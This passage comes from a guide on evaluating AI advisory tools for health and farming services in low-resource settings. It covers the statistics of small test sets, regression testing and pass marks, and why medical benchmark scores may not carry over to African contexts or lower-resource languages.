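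An alternative method, PPI++, starts with the experts' scores and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose experts pass 70% of a sample, and the judge passes 78% of the same sample and 80% of the full test. The full test seems to be slightly easier than the sample, so the estimate rises by up to 2 points, to at most 72%. The exact increase is the 2-point difference multiplied by a weight chosen to keep the uncertainty low. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more stable than the formula when the judge was poor. But it needs new expert labels for every version of the tool, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the sample and the full test contain different kinds of answers.

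Both methods still need experts. They correct only the overall pass rate, not individual verdicts, so a helpline with a corrected pass rate of 82% still doesn't know which of the answers its judge passed are bad. This may be tolerable for ordinary questions about nausea, but a clinician should still read the replies to the test emergencies.

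## How certain is a score when tests are small and answers vary?

Even if experts judge every answer correctly, a test with different questions would give a different score. The same questions might also give a different score on another day, because generative AI can answer one question in several ways. Small organisations have the most trouble with this because they can rarely afford large tests.

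### What the minimum can establish

The Center for Global Development's "minimum viable evaluation" for Level 1 includes the two or three rubric items, safety metric, pass marks and golden dataset of at least 30 to 50 items described earlier. It also includes expert review of the system's answers as the team changes the system.

Software engineers suggest similar numbers. Commey (2026), in *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, recommends 50 to 200 test cases, about a fifth of them unusual or difficult. *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (hamel.dev, 2025) describes a lighter routine in which one expert who understands the users spends half an hour reading 20 to 50 answers after every significant change.

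A test of this size is good at finding common faults. A fault that affects 10% of users' messages has an over 99% chance of appearing at least once in 50 representative questions, and a 96% chance in 30. A fault that affects 1% of messages has only a 39% chance of appearing in 50 questions. Most of the value of a minimum evaluation therefore probably comes from an expert reading the answers, since the score is much less precise than it looks.

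### 45 right out of 50

Suppose a farm adviser answers 45 of 50 test questions correctly. Its score is 90%, but the team wants to know the true rate, meaning the share of all users' questions that it would answer correctly. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If many teams ran tests like this one, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. For 45 out of 50, the interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the adviser might be wrong on anywhere from one question in 25 to one in five.

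| Questions | Interval for a score of 90% |
|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% |
| 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 500 | 87% to 92% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions.

A more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly on small tests. For 49 right out of 50, it gives an upper limit of 102%. For 50 out of 50, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried the formula on simulated tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian alternative.

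*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong scores, based on simulations of many methods on tests of 15 to 100 items. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the test's results, because its intervals were nearly always too narrow at these sizes. All these methods assume the scores are correct, so a team that uses an AI judge also has to allow for the judge's mistakes.

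Results for subgroups are even less certain. If the 50 questions cover five languages equally and the adviser gets 9 out of 10 right in Swahili, the interval for Swahili runs from 60% to 98%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cutoff is partly a matter of judgement, but it would rule out most breakdowns of a minimum-sized test.

The interval also assumes that the questions are independent. Fifty questions that cover 10 topics in five wordings each provide less information than 50 questions on separate topics, because a system that lacks knowledge of a topic may fail all five wordings. A standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of wordings per topic and r is the correlation between results within a topic. If r is 0.5, the 50 questions provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

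### No dangerous answers in 50

Suppose clinicians read a helpline's answers to 50 questions and find none of them dangerous. If 6% of the helpline's answers were dangerous, a test of 50 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰), so a true rate near 6% is hard to rule out. When clinicians find no dangerous answers, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives roughly the highest rate that is still hard to rule out.

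The number of relevant test items is often smaller than 50. If the safety metric is whether the helpline offers a nurse in an emergency, only the emergencies count. With 10 emergencies in the test and a nurse offered in all of them, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be about 26%. The policy brief calls for a "robust" safety metric, but a metric measured on a golden dataset of 30 to 50 items can't be statistically robust, however well the team designs it.

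A team would need about 300 emergencies without a miss to get the upper limit below 1%. In the Rwandan study, a doctor's evaluation cost $9.17 per answer, so evaluating 300 answers would cost about $2,750. A small nonprofit might be able to afford that for one release, but not for every change to its instructions. This is one reason to also search deliberately for dangerous failures.

### Is the new version better?

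A team more often wants to compare two versions than to measure one. Suppose the old version of a tool answers 41 of 50 questions correctly and the new one answers 45. The score has risen from 82% to 90%, which looks like solid progress. Comparing the two versions question by question gives a less impressive picture:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 39 | 2 |
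| Old version wrong | 6 | 3 |

The new version corrected six of the old version's answers but got two questions wrong that the old version had right. The versions did equally well on the other 42 questions, which therefore don't help show which version is better. The exact McNemar test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, ignores such questions. If the versions were equally good, each of the eight changes would be as likely to be a correction as a mistake. The chance of a 6–2 split or a more uneven one, in either direction, would then be 74 in 256, or 0.29.

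This chance is called the p-value, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05 before they call a difference real. Since the new version spoiled two answers, it would have had to correct at least ten to meet that threshold. Arawjo recommends a slightly less cautious form of the test, called mid-p, which gives 0.18 here, still above 0.05.

An interval for the difference is more useful than the p-value. The method Arawjo recommends for paired right-or-wrong scores puts the new version between 4 points worse and 19 points better than the old one. The new version is probably an improvement, but the test is too small to confirm it.

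How large a test would be enough? Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a standard formula that can be written as

N = 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

where N is the number of questions, g is the true gap between the versions, and d is the share of questions that exactly one version gets right. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a p-value below 0.05. In the example, d is 0.16 and g is 0.08, so the team would need about 190 questions. For a gap of 5 points it would need about 500, which fits Commey's rough guide of 400 to 600. With only 50 questions the gap would have to be about 15 points, so nearly every changed answer would have to be a correction.

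The number of questions needed to tell two systems apart rises when they disagree more often. In Kotawala's example, one system is right 65% of the time and the other 60%, and they differ on about a third of the questions. Telling them apart takes 1,028 questions.

A team needs far fewer questions if it tests both versions on the same ones. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that a formula that ignores this pairing typically gives about twice as many required questions as one that accounts for it. To benefit from the pairing, a team has to save the result for each question as well as the total.

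Even very large public tests can't always distinguish between models with similar scores. MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, has 12,032 questions, but by Kotawala's standard it couldn't resolve four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten. A nonprofit choosing a model for its helpline can reasonably ignore gaps that small and choose on price or on how well the model handles the users' language.

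Comparing many versions at once also produces false alarms. Arawjo gives the example of a developer who tries eight models with five sets of instructions on 30 questions. That makes 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs. If all 40 were equally good, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would still flag about 39 pairs as different. Statistical corrections exist, but it is simpler to narrow the choice to two or three candidates and compare those on new questions.

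### Asking the same question again

So far, each system has answered each question once. Suppose a helpline gives the right answer 90% of the time. If its errors are random, the chance that it answers a given question correctly five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If it always fails on the same tenth of the questions, it answers the other 90% correctly all five times.

Both helplines get the same score on a single run, but they probably need different fixes. If a helpline always gets a question wrong, a document may be missing or the model may not know the subject. If it gets the question wrong only now and then, the system can answer it, and the team might make the answers more reliable by changing the settings or adding a check.

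Abrol and colleagues therefore suggest repeating evaluations and looking for the version with the lowest variation between trials as well as the highest accuracy.

Repeated runs can't replace new questions. Suppose the farm adviser always gets the same 45 questions right and the same 5 wrong. Five runs produce 225 right answers out of 250, and a team that treated these as 250 separate questions would report an interval of 86% to 93%. But the four extra runs add no information about other questions, so the correct interval is still 79% to 96%.

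Developers can reduce the variation by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Commey ran two small models on a single computer at temperature zero, and repeating a question always produced an identical answer. Hosted models can still vary at that setting because the hardware and the number of requests the supplier is handling can differ. A team should test at the setting its users will get, since a test at zero is a poor guide to a live service that runs at a higher temperature.

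### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 recent models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then estimated how often it would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a family four times.

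The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The table shows five of the 18 models.

| Model | One try at one question | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
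| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top two models are half a point apart when scored on one try and more than five points apart when all 16 answers must be right. Repeating the questions hardly changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score because it made most of its few errors every time. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lost 16 points from repetition alone. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and the rest from questions that it sometimes failed.

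Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, so the 86% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on everyday questions. On text-only families, which are closer to what a text-message helpline handles, the nine best models got everything right 83% to 97% of the time. The comparison with people is incomplete. People answered one question from each family, once each, with 91% accuracy, so nobody knows how consistent they would have been over 16 answers.

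The benchmark is stronger evidence that small changes to a question matter. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four, it usually failed only one. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version and rarely failed the other three. The versions differ in names, clause order and picture details as well as phrasing, but a test with only one version of each question could still easily miss the one a model fails.

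It makes sense for a small team to write several versions of the questions where a failure would be most serious. A pregnancy helpline could test a question about heavy bleeding in formal Swahili, in a mixture of Swahili and English, and in three misspelled words. Commey describes a related check called metamorphic testing, which asks the same question in different words and compares the answers with each other, so the team doesn't need to write ideal answers. If the helpline offers a nurse for one version but not for another, the team has found a problem without asking a clinician, though answers that agree could still all be wrong.

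### When the system changes

In the summer of 2026, Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions. By the time they ran the evaluation, Google had retired that model, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A helpline built on the older model could have started giving different answers without its developers changing anything.

Some suppliers let developers "pin" a version, which means asking for a specific release of a model rather than the latest one. Commey recommends this because it lets the team decide when to switch. But suppliers eventually retire old versions, so pinning mostly gives the team time to test the replacement.

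A regression test reruns old questions after a change to catch regressions, which are things that used to work but no longer do. Commey's experiment shows why a team should run one even after a change that seems harmless. The experiment added general advice found in many guides, such as to output only what the user requests and to cite sources, to instructions written for specific tasks. It then ran three sets of tests on two small, old models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows how many cases passed.

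| Test | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a fixed format (20 cases) | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Answering from supplied documents (15) | 14 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Following instructions and refusing improper requests (15) | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| All 50 | 42 | 40 | 41 | 41 |

The new instructions improved both models' results on one kind of task and worsened them on tasks with supplied documents. Qwen's total didn't change, so a team that tracked only the total would have missed both effects. In a real adviser, the loss could matter more than the gain, because Llama's new failures with supplied documents included claims that the documents didn't support.

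These differences are tiny. Two spoiled answers and no corrections give a p-value of 0.5, so the experiment can't show how often general advice does harm, only that it can. Llama's two new extraction failures occurred because the model had wrapped the data in formatting marks that the checking program rejected. Regression tests also help find individual failures like these. A team doesn't need statistics to see that an answer was right last week and is wrong today, though it should rerun the question a few times to rule out random variation.

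Commey also tested the parts of the new instructions separately, and blames the general rules rather than the short system message that came with them. That fits the extraction results, where the rules alone caused both of Llama's failures. It fits the document questions less well, because those scores fell only when Commey used the rules and the message together. Testing each edit separately would have missed this drop, so a team should always test the exact combination it plans to release.

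### When to rerun the evaluation

A team should rerun its tests whenever it changes something that could affect the answers, including the instructions, the model, the document collection, the translation tool or a safety check. It also needs to run them on a schedule, because suppliers don't always announce changes. Asking the same few questions every day would be enough to reveal a large shift, and the team could run the full test if the answers look different. The Agency Fund (2025) recommends plotting scores over time, which makes slow declines easier to spot.

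To explain a change in the scores, the team needs a record of what it tested. For each run, a useful record includes:

- the model's exact name and version, and settings such as temperature
- the instructions, and the versions of the document collection and other components
- the version of the golden dataset
- the scorer, including the AI judge's model and instructions
- every answer and its score

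The scorer belongs on the list because suppliers also update the models that serve as AI judges. If scores fall although the tool hasn't changed, the team can rerun the AI judge on some saved answers. If those answers now score lower than they did before, the judge has probably changed.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a new version will work for real users, so Commey suggests releasing it to 5% to 10% of users at first, watching for one or two days, and going back to the old version if problems appear. This suits a large service better than a small one. If a helpline receives 200 messages a day, a new version released to 5% of users would answer only 20 messages in two days. If it answered 5% of messages badly, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no bad answers among those 20. A small helpline would do better to run the new version on a few hundred recent messages without sending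 the answers to users, and have an expert read a sample of the answers.

### Setting a pass mark

Suppose a team wants its farm adviser to be right at least 80% of the time and sets the pass mark at 40 out of 50. A system that is right only 75% of the time would still pass about one time in four. A safer rule is to pass a system only if the lower end of its Wilson interval is above 80%. The table shows what this rule requires and how often a system that is truly right 90% of the time would pass.

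| Questions | Right answers needed | Chance that a 90% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29 (97%) | 18% |
| 50 | 46 (92%) | 43% |
| 100 | 88 (88%) | 80% |
| 200 | 172 (86%) | 97% |

With 50 questions, this rule rejects good systems more often than it accepts them, so the playbook's minimum is too small for a team that wants a demanding pass mark. A minimum of about 100 would be more sensible.

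A system that scores 44 out of 50 hasn't clearly failed either, since its true rate could be well above 80%. The team could release it to a small group, with experts checking the answers, while it prepares a larger test. It should set the size of that test in advance. If it keeps adding questions and stops as soon as the system passes, the system gets many chances to pass by luck. Kotawala found that correcting for continual checking roughly doubled how large a gap between two models had to be to count as real.

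The 80% threshold itself needs a justification. Commey advises against copying thresholds from general guides, and suggests measuring how the current system performs and assessing the consequences of its failures. For a helpline that already has human staff, an obvious starting point is to ask them the same questions. If the nurses score 85%, a pass mark of 95% may be unreasonable, and a system that scores 80% may be worse than the existing service.

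Emergencies need a stricter rule, but a strict rule can also fail a good helpline. If a helpline offers a nurse in all of 59 test emergencies, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of emergencies. But if the team allows no misses in those 59, a helpline that misses only 1% of emergencies would fail 45% of the time. Allowing one miss in 93 test emergencies gives the same assurance, and a helpline with a 1% miss rate would then pass about three times in four. The team should still investigate the miss and fix its cause, even if the helpline passes.

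A team updating a tool already in use may only need to know that the new version isn't much worse, rather than that it is better. In the earlier example, the interval ran from 4 points worse to 19 points better. A team willing to lose 5 points for a much cheaper model could reasonably release the new version, as long as neither of the two spoiled answers concerned an emergency.

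## Why can a strong benchmark result fail to carry over to another country?

Public benchmarks are large enough to give precise scores. MedQA, a standard test based on the US medical licensing exam, has 1,273 questions, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of less than 2 percentage points either way. But that score only measures how well a model answers American exam questions. A Kenyan helpline using the same model in English could give much worse answers, either because correct advice is different in Kenya or because its users phrase their questions differently from exam writers.

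### What counts as correct depends on the place

Suppose a mother asks which vaccines her newborn needs. In Kenya, a complete answer includes BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, which clinics give to babies at birth. In the United States, where tuberculosis is much rarer, doctors don't give it routinely, so a model that has learned American practice might leave it out even when the mother is in Kenya.

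Correct farming advice also varies by country. Digital Green's experts in Bihar recommend the insecticide imidacloprid, but the European Union banned its outdoor use in 2018 to protect bees, so following that advice in a French field would be illegal. The right planting month differs too, because the main rains usually start around March in central Kenya and around June in Senegal. Tutors and legal helplines face the same problem, since each country has its own syllabus and laws.

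Countries already allow for this when they license doctors. A doctor who trained in Kenya must pass the American exam to practise in the United States, and Britain and Australia have their own exams, as noted in a post on The Living Library.

Some of the differences come from what patients and clinics can manage rather than from the diseases. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo et al., 2024) notes that some communities have to give children vaccines such as HPV earlier or later than usual because of access problems. Cancer patients in Africa typically see a doctor much later than patients in Western countries, which affects what the doctor should do at the first visit. A Google blog post about the same project (Asiedu, 2025) adds differences in drug names and affordability. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu et al., 2025) reports that roughly 80% of Africans rely on traditional herbal medicine for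 primary care, so a helpline there should expect questions about mixing herbs with prescribed drugs.

Correct practice can vary even within one country. British hospitals write their own guidelines, which broadly follow the national ones. *Clean & Clear* (2025) reports that these local versions are the main resource doctors use when treating patients.

Who is asking the question also matters. *Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI in health care* (Wanjiru and Newton, 2025) describes cases that Kenyan nurses contributed to PATH's dataset, including deciding which lab test to order when working alone and when to refer a patient with overlapping symptoms. An examiner would probably ask for the diagnosis, but the nurse may need to know what to do without one.

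When a model has no information about the user's location, its answer has to rest on an assumption. PATH's *Large language models for health equity* says that language models have typically been trained on data about health problems and protocols in North America and Europe. The assumption may therefore be wrong for users elsewhere, and they are unlikely to correct it, because people rarely mention which country they are in when they ask for advice in their own country.

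### AfriMed-QA

Olatunji and colleagues built AfriMed-QA to measure how well models answer African medical questions. It has 15,275 questions in English: about 4,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,200 that need a short written answer, and 10,000 of the kind patients ask. The part most comparable to MedQA is a set of 3,910 multiple-choice questions from experts in Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Malawi and South Africa. The organisers told contributors to use only African sources, which ruled out American exam-preparation material, and clinicians checked the contributions.

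The study has scores on both MedQA and the African expert questions for 29 models, and 21 of them did worse on the African questions. These are some of the results:

| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 79.3% | −8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3% | 77.7% | −5.6 |
| GPT-4 | 79.9% | 75.7% | −4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5% | 56.3% | −1.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 59.6% | 60.4% | +0.7 |
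| OpenBioLLM 70B | 58.6% | 66.6% | +8.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.8% | 17.3% | −15.5 |

The median gap was only 1.6 points, but scores fell for every model that got above 70% on MedQA. These are the models a team would be most likely to choose.

The move from American to African questions may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests differ in other ways. Most of the African questions have five options, while MedQA has four, so a random guess is less likely to be right. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the extra option lowers GPT-4o's score by less than 1 point, and that of a model scoring 60% by nearly 3. GPT-4o's gap therefore remains after correcting for this, while some of the smaller gaps disappear. Gemma's 17% is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program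 could read.

The mix of subjects also affects scores. Obstetrics and paediatrics make up almost a third of the African expert questions, and Olatunji and colleagues found that models did worse in both than in fields such as nephrology and rheumatology.

Clinicians who rated models' answers to AfriMed-QA's multiple-choice questions also rated how much each question needed African local expertise. For the ten models with the most ratings, they saw any such need in only about one case in six. GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for correctness in those cases and 4.72 overall, and none of the ten models scored more than about 2% below its overall average in them. So AfriMed-QA seems to test mostly medicine that is the same everywhere, and the gap in scores is weak evidence about how models handle local practice.

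Naming an African place in a question doesn't make the question local. Olatunji and colleagues found that models did better on questions that mentioned African places than on other questions. They call this result counter-intuitive and note that trainees wrote most of the questions that mentioned African places. Replacing "Chicago" with "Kampala" in a set of American questions probably doesn't make it a suitable test for Uganda.

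Scores also differed within Africa. GPT-4o got 87% of the Kenyan questions right, close to its score on MedQA, but only 73% of the Nigerian ones and 70% of the South African ones. There were only 54 South African questions, all on paediatrics, so the interval for that score runs from 57% to 81%. Differences in subject may explain much of the variation between countries. Even so, an African average is a poor guide for a team in Nigeria.

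### Newer scores

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. In the *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025), nine of ten models still scored lower on AfriMed-QA than on MedQA, by 3 to 12 points. But eight of the ten scored higher on AfriMed-QA than on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Differences in the exams' difficulty and content are a simpler explanation for these gaps than distance from American medicine, which would have to be greater for India than for Africa. *MedPRMBench* (2026) also found that models did much better on MedQA than on MedMCQA, and suggests that this is because American-style cases are common in training data and the Indian exam covers more subjects, including basic science.

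In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), two Gemini 3 models scored 94.3% and 95.1% on MedQA, and 88% and 76% on AfriMed-QA. The AfriMed-QA scores may be imprecise, because every one in the report is a multiple of 4, which is what a test of 25 questions would produce. If the test had 25 questions, the two models differ by three answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the higher score runs from 70% to 96%. These results don't settle whether the best current models have a gap between the two benchmarks, or how large it is.

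### A benchmark from Kenyan guidelines

AfriMed-QA collects exam questions that African medical experts consider good. In *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) instead based their benchmark, Alama Health QA, on Kenya's national guidelines for clinicians. It covers dispensaries and health centres, which are levels 2 and 3 of the Kenyan health system.

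The team digitised the guidelines, split them into passages and made them searchable. They gave passages to a small Gemini model, which wrote clinical scenarios, multiple-choice questions and answers with explanations, in English and Swahili. Kenyan physicians helped create and refine the questions, and expert reviewers who did not know where the questions came from checked them for accuracy, clarity and cultural fit. The benchmark contains thousands of question-answer pairs about common outpatient conditions. It measures accuracy and whether a model spots a rare case among common ones, reasons correctly through a series of decisions, and adapts to the setting.

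This design has a big advantage over exam questions because each answer is based on a written national rule. If a model gives a different answer, a reviewer can look up the rule, and if the ministry changes the rule, the team knows which questions to replace.

Using a Gemini model to write questions from clinical guidelines also has weaknesses. The model will tend to include the details needed to apply the guideline, which a patient may leave out. A guideline can also recommend a drug that the local dispensary has run out of. And the questions may be easier for other Gemini models because a model from the same family wrote them, much as some AI judges give higher ratings to answers from their own family.

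Mutisya and colleagues report significant gaps in models' performance on localised scenarios. Testing the same models on equally difficult questions whose answers are the same everywhere would show how much of such a gap comes from Kenyan practice.

### Exam questions contain hints

Multiple-choice questions show a model the right answer among a few wrong ones, but patients don't provide a list of possible answers. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on four medical benchmarks, then removed the answer choices where the questions allowed it and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the written answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. It fell most for MedGemma 4B and 27B, the only models in the study made specifically for medicine.

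The drop in scores probably overstates the problem. Some exam questions have several reasonable answers without the multiple-choice options, and a strict judge would mark down any that differ from the official one. Still, a team that picked a model for its score of 82% would be wrong to expect a similar score on open questions.

Exam questions also nearly always have a right answer. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from half of the questions in samples from MedQA and AfriMed-QA, and told five leading models that they could decline to answer. On average, the models still picked a wrong option about 70% of the time on both sets. Telling them to decline unless highly confident reduced this to 48% on both. Since the rates were the same for American and African questions, this weakness seems to depend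 little on geography.

But it matters more for a helpline than for an exam, because users often leave out important details. The same study also tested the models on open-ended health questions that lacked necessary details but contained no obvious danger signs. Depending on the model, they answered without asking for more information 73% to 96% of the time. If the missing detail is which drugs the local clinic stocks, a model that doesn't ask will probably assume the clinic is well stocked.

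A model can also do well on a test of medical knowledge and still do much worse than nurses at making decisions about patients. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*, Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) tested four models that give a probability for each option without writing out any reasoning. The best score on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, was 0.99 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfection gets 1. But in deciding how urgently emergency patients needed care, the best model was right 56% of the time, while triage nurses were right 85% of the time. Models that write out their reasoning did 3 to 5 points better across the tasks where the researchers compared the two kinds, much less than the nurses' lead. Yang and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, of which 44.5% tested medical knowledge and only 5% used data from real patient care.

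### Questions that the model has seen before

MedQA has been public for years and is widely copied online, so many models have probably trained on some of its American questions. That familiarity could also exaggerate the gap between scores on MedQA and AfriMed-QA, whose expert questions were new when Olatunji and colleagues tested the models.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorisation by showing each model only the answer choices and asking it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models did this for about one question in four. But their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of their scores. The researchers acknowledge that the method is indirect. A model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options, and it may have seen a question without being able to reproduce it.

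AfriMed-QA has the same problem now that it is public. Asiedu writes that Google used it to help train MedGemma. The MedGemma 1.5 report says all its test data came from sources, or portions of sources, that Google kept out of training, which prevents the model from simply remembering the answers. But training on other questions from the same collection can still teach a model how its questions are written, which can raise the model's score without making it more useful to a nurse in Malawi.

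### What an average leaves out

An overall score can also hide weakness in the subject a tool will be used for. Obstetrics and gynaecology account for 17% of AfriMed-QA's expert questions. A model that got 60% of those right and 84% of the rest would score about 80% overall. A maternal health helpline that looked only at overall scores would choose it over a model that got 78% right in every subject.

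Olatunji and colleagues found that models did relatively badly in several subjects that are very important in LMICs, including infectious diseases, paediatrics and obstetrics. Smaller models also had trouble with questions about the "most common" diagnosis or "most likely" next step, whose answers depend on which diseases are common locally. This is a particular concern for tools that run offline on cheap phones, because they have to use small models.

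This is easy to fix if the benchmark labels its questions by subject. AfriMed-QA has 660 expert questions on obstetrics and gynaecology, enough for a margin of error of 3 or 4 points. Results for groups of patients are harder to check, because exam questions may not record whether the patient is poor, lives far from a hospital or has dark skin, on which a rash can look different.

### Will better models close the gap?

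There is a good case that general progress matters more than local tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 56% of the African expert questions right, GPT-4 got 76% and GPT-4o got 79%. The gap with American MedQA scores grew from 1 point to 9 across these models, but a patient in Ghana benefits from the 23-point rise regardless. In Rwanda, as described earlier, models that nobody had adapted to the country outscored local clinicians.

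Evidence from real clinics also suggests that language models can give advice suited to countries other than the United States. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan primary care clinics that had a language model built into their medical records system. The system's advice on managing patients agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. However, the physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of cases, so advice can follow local guidelines and still be dangerous. Because the study evaluated a complete system, it doesn't show how closely the underlying model's advice would have matched those guidelines on its own.

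More capable models may not fully solve this problem, because some local facts are not available when a model is trained. Training that ends in March cannot teach a model which drugs a dispensary will have in April, or what a ministry will put in next year's guidelines. Rutunda and colleagues think that differences in disease, symptoms and health infrastructure probably explain part of why models' scores vary by geography. A more capable model may be better at using local information or asking for it, but someone still has to provide it.

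Small models may not give better answers even when retrieval improves. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on the device. For Kenyan cases, its developers raised the share of retrieved passages that were relevant from 27% to 40%, but the answers didn't improve. They contained about 13% of the key facts with the original retrieval and 18% with no retrieval.

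Both sides could be right about different tools, so a team is better off testing its own. One way is to write two groups of equally difficult questions, one where the local answer matches the American one and one where it differs, as with BCG. Suppose a model gets 27 of 30 right in the first group and 18 of 30 in the second. That difference is unlikely to be chance, so the model probably has a local gap. The team can then rerun the second group with the relevant guideline passage attached to each question. If the score rises to 27, the model only lacked the information, and good retrieval should fix most of the problem. If it stays at 18, the team probably needs a different model. If the two groups score about the same in the first test, the optimists are probably right about this tool, although 30 questions in each group would miss a small gap.

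### Use benchmarks to make a shortlist

Benchmarks are still useful for ruling models out. A model that gets 55% on medical exams in English is unlikely to make a good health adviser anywhere, and a team can check published scores for free. The team should look first at the benchmark closest to its own work, such as the obstetrics questions in AfriMed-QA for a maternal helpline in Ghana. In the Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise*, a group of researchers, funders and developers calls for more benchmarks made for particular sectors, covering skills such as teaching or detecting medical emergencies. These would help teams make better shortlists, though a shared test of emergency detection couldn't include each helpline's own referral rules.

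The team can then test the shortlisted models in its own system, with local experts deciding what counts as correct. The results may reverse the benchmark's order. Suppose model A beats model B by 3 points on MedQA, but B gets 44 of the team's 50 questions right and A gets 35. If A got only two of the six questions that B missed, the difference is probably not due to luck, and the team should choose B.

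## How much worse do systems perform in lower-resource languages?

Many users of development tools don't write in English, and a model that gives good advice in English may give worse advice in Swahili or Zulu. How much worse depends heavily on the model. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, tested five commercial models and nine open ones, which anyone can download. On average, the commercial models' accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower in Swahili than in English, and 9 points lower in Zulu. The open models' accuracy was 22 points lower in Swahili and 40 points lower in Zulu.

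A lower-resource language has little digital text and labelled data for training and testing models. It can still have many speakers; Swahili, for example, has more than 100 million.

### Why performance varies by language

The most obvious cause of weaker performance is a lack of training data. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that English made up over 92% of the training text of GPT-3, an early large language model. It suggests that three problems act together in lower-resource languages: little text overall, little medical text, and tokenizers that suit the language badly. A model might learn everyday Zulu from news sites but have almost no Zulu descriptions of pre-eclampsia in its training data.

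A tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens before the model reads it. Developers build its vocabulary from a sample of text by merging sequences of letters that often occur together. A common English word usually becomes one token, while a Zulu word breaks into several, and text in a rare script can break into individual bytes. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared 11 tokenizers on professional translations of the same sentences. These are the results for GPT-5's tokenizer:

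| Language | Script | Tokens per word | Compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Hausa | Latin | 1.64 | 1.35 |
| Swahili | Latin | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| Kinyarwanda | Latin | 2.29 | 1.88 |
| Bambara | Latin | 2.41 | 1.98 |
| Zulu | Latin | 2.75 | 2.26 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 8.97 | 7.36 |
| Bambara | N'Ko | 10.86 | 8.92 |

Bambara appears twice because people write it in two scripts. Text with the same meaning takes over four times as many tokens per word in N'Ko as in the other script.

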